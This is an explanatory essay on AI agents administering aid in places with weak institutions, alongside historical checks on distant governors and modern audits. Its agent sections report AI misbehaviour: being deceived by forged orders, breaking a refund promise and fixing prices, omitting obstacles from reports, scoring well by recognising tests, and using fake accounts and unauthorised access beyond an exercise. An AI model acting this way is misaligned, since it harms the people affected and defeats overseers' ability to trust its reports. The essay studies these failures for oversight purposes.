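Where no court has ruled on a question, the agent has to guess. Suppose it refuses any order it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being illegal. In a country with settled law, few ordinary tasks would come near that limit. In a district where nobody knows who owns the grazing land or which decrees are still in force, half of its tasks might have a 40% chance of being illegal. The agent would then have to refuse much useful work, or raise its limit and help with more abuses. Models can get the law wrong even where it is clear, as they did with Colombian law.

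In Kakuma, it is hard to decide whose law applies. The refugees live under Kenyan law, but UN agencies manage much of their aid and are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts. Donors add their own conditions. An agent that sorted refugees into categories could follow every rule it knew about, and no judge could correct its reading of those rules.

King Leopold ruled the Congo Free State by decree, so an agent that obeyed local law would have carried out much of his policy. International law can set a minimum standard, because treaties forbid torture and forced labour regardless of what a local ruler decrees. That would rule out the worst orders but would not settle whether a herder with forty goats is poor enough for a ration. Anthropic asks Claude to support checks on power whether or not the law requires them, so the decision again depends on values a company chose.

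### Agents in charge of a shop

In some of the longest trials of AI agents working on their own, the agents sold snacks. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold some items below cost. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

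A second phase used newer models and better tools, and required the agent to look up costs before quoting a price. The business then mostly made money, but the agent still had a poor grasp of the law. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, until someone pointed this out. It also offered to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

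The agent could be misled about who was in charge. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters gave it forged documents in which the company's board suspended the AI "chief executive" that supervised the shop. The agent accepted them and gave away its stock, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. A ranking of who may give orders does little good if the agent cannot check who is giving them. Anyone in a newsroom can see that the shelves are empty, but a headman who deceived an agent with a forged letter from the ministry might go undetected for much longer.

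In a simulated version of the business, Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance over a year. The company reported in February 2026 that the model made more money than any earlier one. It also promised a customer a refund that it never sent, and agreed prices with rival shops. The earlier agents had failed mostly by being too generous to whoever was talking to them. Opus 4.6 instead followed its instruction at the expense of simulated people who could not complain to anyone.

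These trials ended in early 2026 at the latest, and today's models are much better at business. Performance improved between the two phases partly because the models were better and partly because people added procedures after seeing what had gone wrong.

### When everyone has a task and nobody has the whole

A distant government would probably use many agents, each with its own part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that behave well alone also behave well in such a team. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

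Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. With a budget of $1,000 per patient, the software could treat only 14 people, so it would miss half of the cases even if it chose perfectly. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between overspending and letting people die.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, a difference of about 16 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

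Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

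Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can make a large team less likely than a single agent to check the whole system. If an agent working alone does so 90% of the time, and each member of a team of nine does so only 10% of the time, the chance that anyone on the team checks is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Even so, developers usually want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, since an agent that rewrites other people's work can also do damage.

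Group chats did not consistently close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write down the system's safety requirements and name a safety lead who could change any file, regardless of which agent had written it.

A team of agents that recommended news articles was also less safe than a single agent, though diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, but the largest on the sepsis task. A good result on one task therefore did not predict how the same model's teams would behave on another. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and it used a Claude model to judge from the transcripts what the agents had noticed and done.

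### Agents with different people to serve

All nine agents on the sepsis team shared a goal. In real deployments, agents will often act for different people who want the same food, land or money. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five recent models.

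| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

The first two rows give the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one. In the remaining setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

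Larger teams often stalled. When the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. This interference usually ended with more valuable work completed, so better-behaved models were not always more productive.

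The clinic is the closest of the four to an aid programme. Its calendar was full, so an agent could book an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients Opus 5 failed in those scenarios, some agent had all the facts by the end, but none acted on them. Agents often booked a later day or, with Sonnet 5, suggested self-care or the emergency department.

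Clear instructions fixed most of this. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to substitute anything for a same-day appointment, to act on information from another caller, such as a relative, and to finish booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, better than a single agent without the instructions. But the researchers could write those instructions because they had counted the missed patients and knew why each was missed. A health ministry that received only a list of completed bookings would have had no reason to change anything.

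Agents also made claims about people that their information did not support, in 58% of the Opus 5 team trials on meals and trips and 53% of the Sonnet 5 trials. These percentages are uncertain because Opus 5 identified the claims, including those in its own trials, and nobody checked its labels against human judgements. Paliskara and colleagues could not show that these claims caused the poor results.

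### Leaving out the bad news

An agent in a periphery may also be the only source of information about its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. They did about as well as the previous model on most of OpenAI's tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions), but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

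OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports this problem in two tests with obstacles such as a missing file. The models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduced the omissions.

Such an omission would be easy to miss in a ration programme. Suppose an agent has to check the records of fifty villages, but three villages' files are missing. If it reports that it checked all available records and found 200 ineligible households, both statements may be true, but the ministry will assume that it covered every village. The propaganda department in J. Prefecture misled its superiors in much the same way, but did so to protect its bosses. An AI agent may do it without that motive, perhaps because training rewarded reports that looked like finished work.

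OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. This is one writer's interpretation, and the scores would also be similar if nothing had changed.

### Behaving well because it is a test

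A model that recognises tests can score better without behaving better anywhere else. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, its failure rate in testing will be 1%. If a new version recognises 99% of them, the rate will fall to 0.1%, and the developer may announce a tenfold improvement even though the model still misbehaves 10% of the time outside tests.

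Researchers are having this dispute about a cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute set for Claude Mythos 5 and reported on in August 2026. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

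Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models detecting that they were being tested. Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests.

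Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The outside company that built the exercises had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents the company had found by then partly to poor security, and also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

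Such incidents seem to be rare. After finding the fourth one, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. It found no other cases as serious. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident, and a search for internet access would not find a model that treated people badly through the channels it was supposed to use.

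This kind of mistake could matter in a periphery. A model that sees a village only as rows in a database, and never hears from its residents, has little evidence that they are real. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes how models treat them.

### The same model in a different place

The case for relying on trained values is strongest when models are compared with people. The model used in a refugee camp is the same one its developer tested, while oaths of office never provided a comparable guarantee about governors.

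Training can also correct a known fault. OpenAI built a test from a 2026 incident in which agents working on a security task caused serious harm to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, without the company's usual safeguards, an earlier model went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

A model that fails none of 100 trials could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million decisions. Even that estimate assumes that the decisions resemble the trials. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

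The sepsis experiment is better evidence on this question because the model, the task and the patients were the same in both arrangements. Working in a team instead of alone was enough to make Mythos Preview's software miss more than half of the cases it would or could otherwise have caught. Moving from a software company's tests to a district with unwritten land rights and a disputed government changes far more. Even if the values are the same in both places, they do not produce the same behaviour.

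Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction between pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. The company considers severe, hidden, pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It also expects little harm from context-dependent misalignment, but accepts that this may be harder to find and more harmful than it thinks. It rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

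METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither.

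If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, much of the present safety will be lost as models become more capable. Their conclusion also covers only catastrophes, and a model that poses almost no catastrophic risk could still wrongly refuse food to thousands of families.

Under a legitimate government, an agent in a periphery mostly needs to notice harm outside its own task and report it candidly. Current agents have trouble with both, although named responsibilities and clear instructions help a great deal. Under an illegitimate government, the agent needs to refuse. Anthropic's constitution says this explicitly, but the government chooses the model and controls what it sees. If an official describes a list of dissidents as ration cheats, even a model with excellent values may help cut off their food.

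## What can stand in for missing institutions

Good values in an AI system cannot protect people from officials who lie to it, so someone else has to be able to expose or overrule those officials. Where courts, newspapers and elected councils are missing, rulers and campaigners have tried substitutes. One of the oldest is to put governors on trial when they come home.

### Trials of returning governors

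In 149 BC Rome set up a permanent court to recover money that its governors had extorted in the provinces. A law of about 123 BC let non-citizens bring cases themselves, doubled the damages and offered Roman citizenship to those who won. Nobody could sue a governor until he left office.

Double damages deter theft only if conviction is likely. A governor who steals 100 and has to repay 200 if convicted comes out ahead on average if the chance of conviction is below 50%, and bribes could lower that chance. Cicero, who prosecuted Gaius Verres in 70 BC for plundering Sicily, said Verres had planned to keep one year's profits, spend a second year's on his defenders, and save the third and richest year's for the jury. Cicero predicted that the provinces would soon ask Rome to abolish the court, because governors would then need to steal only enough for themselves.

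Verres fled into exile, but a jury could also punish an innocent man. In 92 BC the jurors came from the equestrian order, a wealthy class with interests in tax collection. They convicted Publius Rutilius Rufus of robbing the people of Asia, a province where he had helped to restrain the tax collectors. He retired to that province after his conviction.

Spain required an official in its American colonies to undergo a trial, called a *residencia*, at the end of his term. A judge questioned witnesses in secret and then took complaints from the public, including both settlers and Indigenous people. Because the trial was a routine part of the job, nobody had to persuade a prosecutor to begin one. But the judge was often the official's successor, who might want a bribe or might go easy on him in the hope of similar treatment later.

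The people of Bengal had no such opportunity to complain about Warren Hastings, their British governor-general until 1785. Only the House of Commons could impeach him, and it did so in 1787 after Edmund Burke accused him of extortion and abuse of power. The House of Lords tried Hastings from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him, but his defence cost him about £70,000, which may have worried his successors.

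| | Who could start a case | Who judged it | How often it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman extortion court | Provincials, usually with a Roman advocate | Senators or equestrians, depending on the period | Both convictions and acquittals were common in the few dozen known cases, which tend to involve famous men |
| Spanish *residencia* | It was routine, and any resident could add a complaint | A judge, often the successor | Fines were common and ruin was rare |
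| British impeachment | The House of Commons | The House of Lords | Hastings was acquitted, and Parliament impeached no later colonial governor |

Trials could warn the next governor and sometimes compensate victims, but the harm continued until the governor left. Trials also relied on the governor's fear of disgrace or ruin, which an AI system does not have. To deter misuse of such a system, a court would have to try the officials who instruct it or the company that runs it.

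### Auditors and village meetings

Audits can uncover misconduct while a programme is still running. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared audits with village meetings in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with a government grant. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, checked suppliers' prices and asked villagers what they had been paid. They compared their estimate of each road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, 24% of the spending was missing.

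Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely come. In the others, the chance was about 4%. Guaranteeing an audit cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or roughly $700 of a typical $8,800 grant. Because the 24% is an average across both groups, this implies that about 28% went missing in villages without a guaranteed audit and almost 20% in villages with one.

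The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found proof of a crime. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, where officials might have to face their neighbours. When officials expected an audit, they also gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, perhaps as a substitute for stealing money.

Olken also tried to strengthen the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, in about two-thirds of the same 608 villages, chosen at random whether or not they were certain to be audited. Normally only 30–50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults came, mostly from the village elite. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and some villages also got anonymous comment forms. Neither had a clear effect on total missing spending. The invitations did reduce theft from wages, which workers had a personal reason to check,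 but not from materials, which made up three-quarters of the cost. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, because village governments tended to pass them to their own supporters.

In 2003, Brazil began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. Teams of 10 to 15 well-paid auditors spent a week or two in each place checking accounts and inspecting buildings. They sent their reports to prosecutors, police and courts, and published them online. By February 2015 the government had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

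Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared Brazilian municipalities that had already been audited with others facing their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in those audited before. About 30% of audited funds were missing, so an 8% cut would leave over 27% missing. This effect is smaller than Indonesia's reduction of 8 percentage points, which was more than a quarter of the missing money, but the two results are not directly comparable because the Brazilian study measures what an earlier audit adds when everyone already faces some risk of one.

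News of audits also spread. In municipalities with local media, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. But Avis and colleagues estimate that 72% of the overall reduction came from fear of legal consequences, and an audit made later legal action 20% more likely. Much of this effect could disappear in a place without prosecutors or judges. The Indonesian result is more encouraging for such places, because public embarrassment seems to have had some effect without many prosecutions.

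Both countries had a central audit agency that could send people into the field. An automated system's log would make it easier to check a million decisions, but Olken's engineers had to dig up the road because the paperwork overstated what was in it. Auditing a ration system likewise means visiting families, including those it refused.

### Monitors from outside the government

The secret memorials of Qing China depended on officials informing on one another. In a more recent Chinese experiment, a non-governmental organisation checked whether cities were publishing information about pollution, such as which firms had broken the rules, as the central government required. Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, scored 50 cities from 0 to 100 for compliance. The Institute of Public and Environmental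 Affairs, a Chinese environmental group, published the scores of 25 cities chosen at random, while the other 25 did not know they were being scored.

| | Scores published | Scores kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| After one year | 48.8 | 41.5 |
| After two years | 53.4 | 46.3 |

Publication raised scores by about 7 points in both years, although the second-year result is less certain. Full compliance with the rules would have earned 60 points. The researchers picked cities they expected to respond well, so the effect elsewhere may be smaller.

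Public anger does not seem to explain the improvement. Anderson and colleagues found little sign of a response in social media posts or petitions, and think the scores worked by making it cheaper for the central government to check on cities. In their model, the centre decides whether to check and the city decides whether to comply. The probability that a city breaks the rules is

c/(eδ)

where c is the cost of checking, δ is what the city's failure costs the centre in public discontent, and e is the share of that cost the centre can recover by enforcing the rules. If c is 3, e is 0.5 and δ is 10, cities break the rules 60% of the time. If an outside group does part of the work and c falls to 2, the figure falls to 40%.

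The model suggests that this approach may fail in a periphery because the centre gains too little from enforcing the rules. If residents' discontent costs the centre only 3 instead of 10, enforcement can recover at most 1.5. That is less than even the lower cost of checking, which is 2, so the centre has no reason to check. The centre must also be able to penalise local officials by more than they gain from ignoring it, and Anderson and colleagues warn that weaker authoritarian governments may not be able to.

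A related experiment found a similar result for pollution itself. The 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality* reports that local governments cleaned up polluted waterways better when they received the results of citizens' monitoring. In both cases the government wanted the information, or at least tolerated the people who collected it. China bans groups from openly pressing officials to change policy, and a group that embarrassed the central government might not have lasted long. Outside monitors can also lose their independence, as the firms that ran China's air-monitoring stations seem to have done when cities gave them other work.

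### Sharing power with the people on the spot

Residents already know much of what an outside monitor has to find out. The political scientist Sean Gailmard argues in *Building a New Imperial State* (2017) that this is partly why the English Crown accepted elected assemblies in its American colonies. A governor could take so much from the settlers that they had little reason to clear land or build businesses, which also reduced the Crown's revenue. An assembly that controlled local taxes could restrain the governor.

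In an invented example, a colony produces goods worth 100 a year, and the Crown receives a tenth. Settlers could double production by investing, but they won't if the governor will take most of the gain. An assembly that limits his share would raise the Crown's income from 10 to 20, despite the Crown giving up some control. In Gailmard's model, an assembly has this effect when investment is moderately profitable. If investment were extremely profitable, settlers would invest despite a greedy governor, and if it were barely profitable, no assembly could persuade them to.

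The argument explains how a ruler with no interest in democracy might still accept a local check on his own agent. It applies less well to refugees or occupied people whose prosperity doesn't benefit the centre. The assemblies also answered to propertied settlers and excluded enslaved and indigenous people, so an assembly could restrain a governor while helping its own voters exploit everyone else.

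In *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire* (2022), the economist Roger Myerson describes a different substitute, the district officers who ran much of British Africa. Each officer supervised about 50,000 people and spent at least a couple of months a year touring their villages. His wide powers let him make bargains with local leaders on the spot. Officers kept written records of promises so that their successors could honour them.

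The system had some protection against abuse. Officers moved to a new district every few years, and people could then complain about the old officer to the new one. A provincial commissioner, usually a former district officer himself, supervised three or four districts and stayed in his post longer than the officers did. If unrest broke out, he might ask whether the district officer had toured enough to see it coming.

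Myerson does not defend colonial rule and accepts that it often turned chiefs into local despots who answered only to the district officer. He thinks a modern mission could avoid this by working with broadly representative councils and leaving after a strictly limited term. He cites the historian Margery Perham, who in the 1930s compared district officers to scaffolding that the builders should eventually take down.

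His evidence mainly shows that British rule kept order, not that it served the people under it. Officials who wanted to preserve colonial rule had good reason to prefer an obedient chief to a council, and a modern intervening power might too. But a district officer could hear a complaint and change a decision during the same visit. An aid agency that replaces its field staff with software loses that ability unless it leaves someone in the district with the authority to overrule the software.

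### Watching El Fasher from space

Some places are too dangerous for auditors or field staff. In April 2023 war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University used satellite images and online videos to follow the fighting in the Darfur region. By July 2023, after the RSF had killed Masalit civilians in West Darfur, the lab concluded that the RSF would probably attack El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, where many displaced people had taken refuge.

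In *Written Testimony* to a British parliamentary committee, the lab's director, Raymond (2026), says he told members of the UN Security Council that month that they had about four months before the roads dried out and RSF trucks could move. He recommended sending a UN brigade from South Sudan, though he thought the council was unlikely to do so. In January 2024 the lab gave up its US government funding so it could issue warnings independently.

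The siege began in spring 2024 and lasted more than eighteen months. The lab published nearly 70 reports during that time. Raymond says it also privately briefed Britain's Foreign Office more than two dozen times, starting in July 2023. The RSF captured the city on 26 October 2025 and began killing civilians on a large scale. Middle East Eye reported that within about two days the lab had corroborated accounts of systematic killings.

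The images could also show some of what the RSF did next. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025) reports that the lab found at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains, 38% of which were no longer visible by late November. Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab 'confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher'* reports that about 90 burial mounds appeared in one cemetery in the weeks before the takeover, but no new ones appeared in the month after it.

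The lab said in December that its evidence could not support a death toll. Raymond later said that at least 60,000 people may have been killed. He calls this estimate conservative and bases it on the satellite images, witnesses, news reports and UN figures. The UN human rights office had counted at least 6,000 killings in the first days. The RSF's own videos helped to identify what the satellite images showed, but a more careful force might not have published them.

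No outside force protected the city. Raymond calls this a collective and preventable failure, but he is describing how governments treated his own advice. Even a prompt decision might not have produced a peacekeeping force in time. Still, governments had more than two years of warnings, so a lack of information cannot explain much of the failure.

The evidence has been more useful to investigators. A UN fact-finding mission said the killings bore the hallmarks of genocide. The Irish Times' *New evidence links Sudan attacks to top leadership, ICC says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the International Criminal Court (ICC) said new evidence linked attacks in Darfur to top leaders. But Radio Dabanga's *Investigations into El Geneina and El Fasher in Darfur 'have made progress'* (2026) reports that the RSF was not cooperating and that three earlier suspects were still free. A year after the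 city fell, the investigation was continuing, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

Exposure does not seem to have deterred the RSF either. The UN mission warned in July 2026 that similar patterns were emerging in another city, El-Obeid, according to Arab News' *UN launches urgent inquiry into Sudan's El-Obeid after finding 'hallmarks of genocide'* (2026). Later that month, the RSF's leader told his fighters to consider themselves "unleashed", as AFP's *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan* (2026) reports. By then, Amnesty International was calling for an international protection force, according to allAfrica's *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'* (2026).

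### Recourse against an automated decision

Most people whom an automated system treats wrongly need someone to take up their case and someone else with the power to change the result, rather than a war crimes court.

Local civil society groups can do the first job, as they do for displaced people in eastern Congo. Forus suggests that technology companies entering countries with weak regulators should help pay for such groups. That would put more caseworkers in the field, but a group might hesitate to criticise the company that pays its salaries. Having companies pay into a fund that someone else controls would reduce this problem. Groups also need access to the case file, since they cannot challenge a score without knowing what went into it.

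The second job requires a person who can look at new evidence and reverse the decision. South Africa's grant system shows how little an appeal achieves if officials only check the same database again. A reviewer in a ration programme should be able to visit a household, restore its rations that day and report recurring errors to whoever maintains the system.

Whether people keep their benefits while they wait for a review matters a great deal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off a person's welfare payments. Suppose a system flags 1,000 households for removal from a food programme, 200 of them wrongly. If a ration costs $10 a month and reviews take three months, feeding everyone during the review would cost $24,000 in rations for the 800 households that do not qualify. It would also prevent 600 household-months of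 wrongful hunger, at $40 each. An agency that cannot afford this could at least start with the cases where losing rations would be most dangerous.

A system's authority can also have an expiry date. Parliament set one for the East India Company, which governed much of India under a charter renewed about every twenty years. Renewals brought inquiries and new restrictions. In 1813 the company lost its monopoly on most trade with India, and in 1833 it lost its remaining commercial business. Twenty years was a long time to wait, but the company needed Parliament's permission to continue, so its critics did not need a majority to stop it.

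An automated system could have to get a new permit every six months, based on household visits and a hearing at which anyone may complain, much like a *residencia*. When a permit expires, the programme should fall back on something safe, such as continuing to feed everyone already on the list. Otherwise, families could go hungry because an official missed a deadline.

Software can also change between renewals. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A major change to the model would count as a change to the rules and require a new official process. Courts would defer to an agency's decisions only if the agency had properly audited its system. The deference rule assumes working courts, but a donor could make the dossier a condition of funding anywhere.

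People with no court of their own can sometimes sue in the operator's home country. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue a mining company and its London-based parent in England over pollution, partly because they might not have been able to fund such a case or find suitable lawyers for it in Zambia. American courts have become less open to foreign claims. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that a statute often used in human rights cases did not generally cover conduct abroad.

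Suing a government can take even longer. In 2013 Britain agreed to pay £19.9 million in compensation and costs to more than 5,000 Kenyans whom colonial officials had abused in the 1950s. Many other victims had died by then. Liability in home-country courts gives companies with assets there a reason to be careful, but it does little for someone who needs food this month, or for refugees whose rations come from a UN agency with legal immunity.

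### Laws without anyone to enforce them

A national AI law may not provide all this, because the government may be unable to enforce it. Bangladesh's new AI policy, released in early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former Bangladeshi civil servants, doubt that the government can carry out the policy. They expect one of the new bodies to begin with about a dozen officials on loan from a ministry, most of whom know nothing about machine learning.

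Other countries have similar gaps. Rwanda's AI policy needed $76.5 million over five years, but by 2023 the government had raised $1.2 million. Ghana and Rwanda have not yet opened the responsible AI offices they promised. Indonesia still lacks the ethics council proposed in its 2020 strategy. Even in the European Union, only eight of 27 member states had formally chosen their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline.

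Chowdhury and Das argue that an unenforceable law does harm because it leads people to believe they are protected when they are not. They recommend starting with one well-funded regulator, trained civil servants and two or three sectors. They also want government databases linked. That could help a regulator, but when Jharkhand linked its databases, it cancelled the ration cards of families whose records did not match. A safer version would let officials use linked data to find people who are not getting benefits they are due, and require a visit before anyone loses a benefit.

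A regulator with a dozen staff could not assess hundreds of algorithms, but it could check whether each ration shop has a named person who can overrule the scanner. It could also decline to renew a system's permit if the operator does not publish how many refusals it reversed. Donors can write some of these requirements into contracts and withhold money to enforce them, even where the state is weak. They are less likely to do so when a harmful system saves them money.

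### Whether to deploy at all

If none of these substitutes is available, it may be safest not to use the system, depending on what would happen without it. In Togo, most of the people paid by phone during the lockdown would probably have received nothing for months otherwise. In Jharkhand, shops were already handing out grain before the fingerprint machines arrived, and the machines on their own made some households worse off without reducing theft.

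Whether an automated system does more good than harm can depend on how quickly its errors are corrected. For example, a system might get rations to 100 more hungry families a month than clerks do, but have a 10% chance of containing a flaw that wrongly cuts off 2,000 families. Over two years, it would provide 2,400 extra family-months of food. The expected harm from the flaw is 200 family-months for each month it goes uncorrected, so it would outweigh the benefit if correction took more than a year.

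| Time until someone corrects the flaw | Expected loss, in family-months of food | Gain minus loss over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 400 | +2,000 |
| 6 months | 1,200 | +1,200 |
| 24 months | 4,800 | −2,400 |

The same software would therefore be worth using in a district with a good complaints process but too dangerous in one without. A six-month permit could make it worth using in the second district too, if inspectors reliably found the flaw when the permit came up for renewal. The calculation also assumes that one family's gain of a ration cancels out another's loss, which is hard to defend if the family that lost its ration had come to rely on the food.

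An agency can automate only part of its work. It could let software approve applications but leave every refusal to a person, so that a software error would be more likely to waste money than to leave someone hungry. It could use satellites to find failing crops without using phone records to rank families. It could also try a system first in a district where journalists and lawyers can examine it, although some flaws will appear only in more remote places.

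Refusing to deploy is easier to justify when mistakes kill people or when the authorities intend to persecute people. Better audits of Xinjiang's policing platform might have helped the police more accurately identify the people they wanted to detain. A company that declines such work may lose it to a less scrupulous rival, but the rival may be slower, worse or more expensive, and the delay can matter to the people the system would have targeted.
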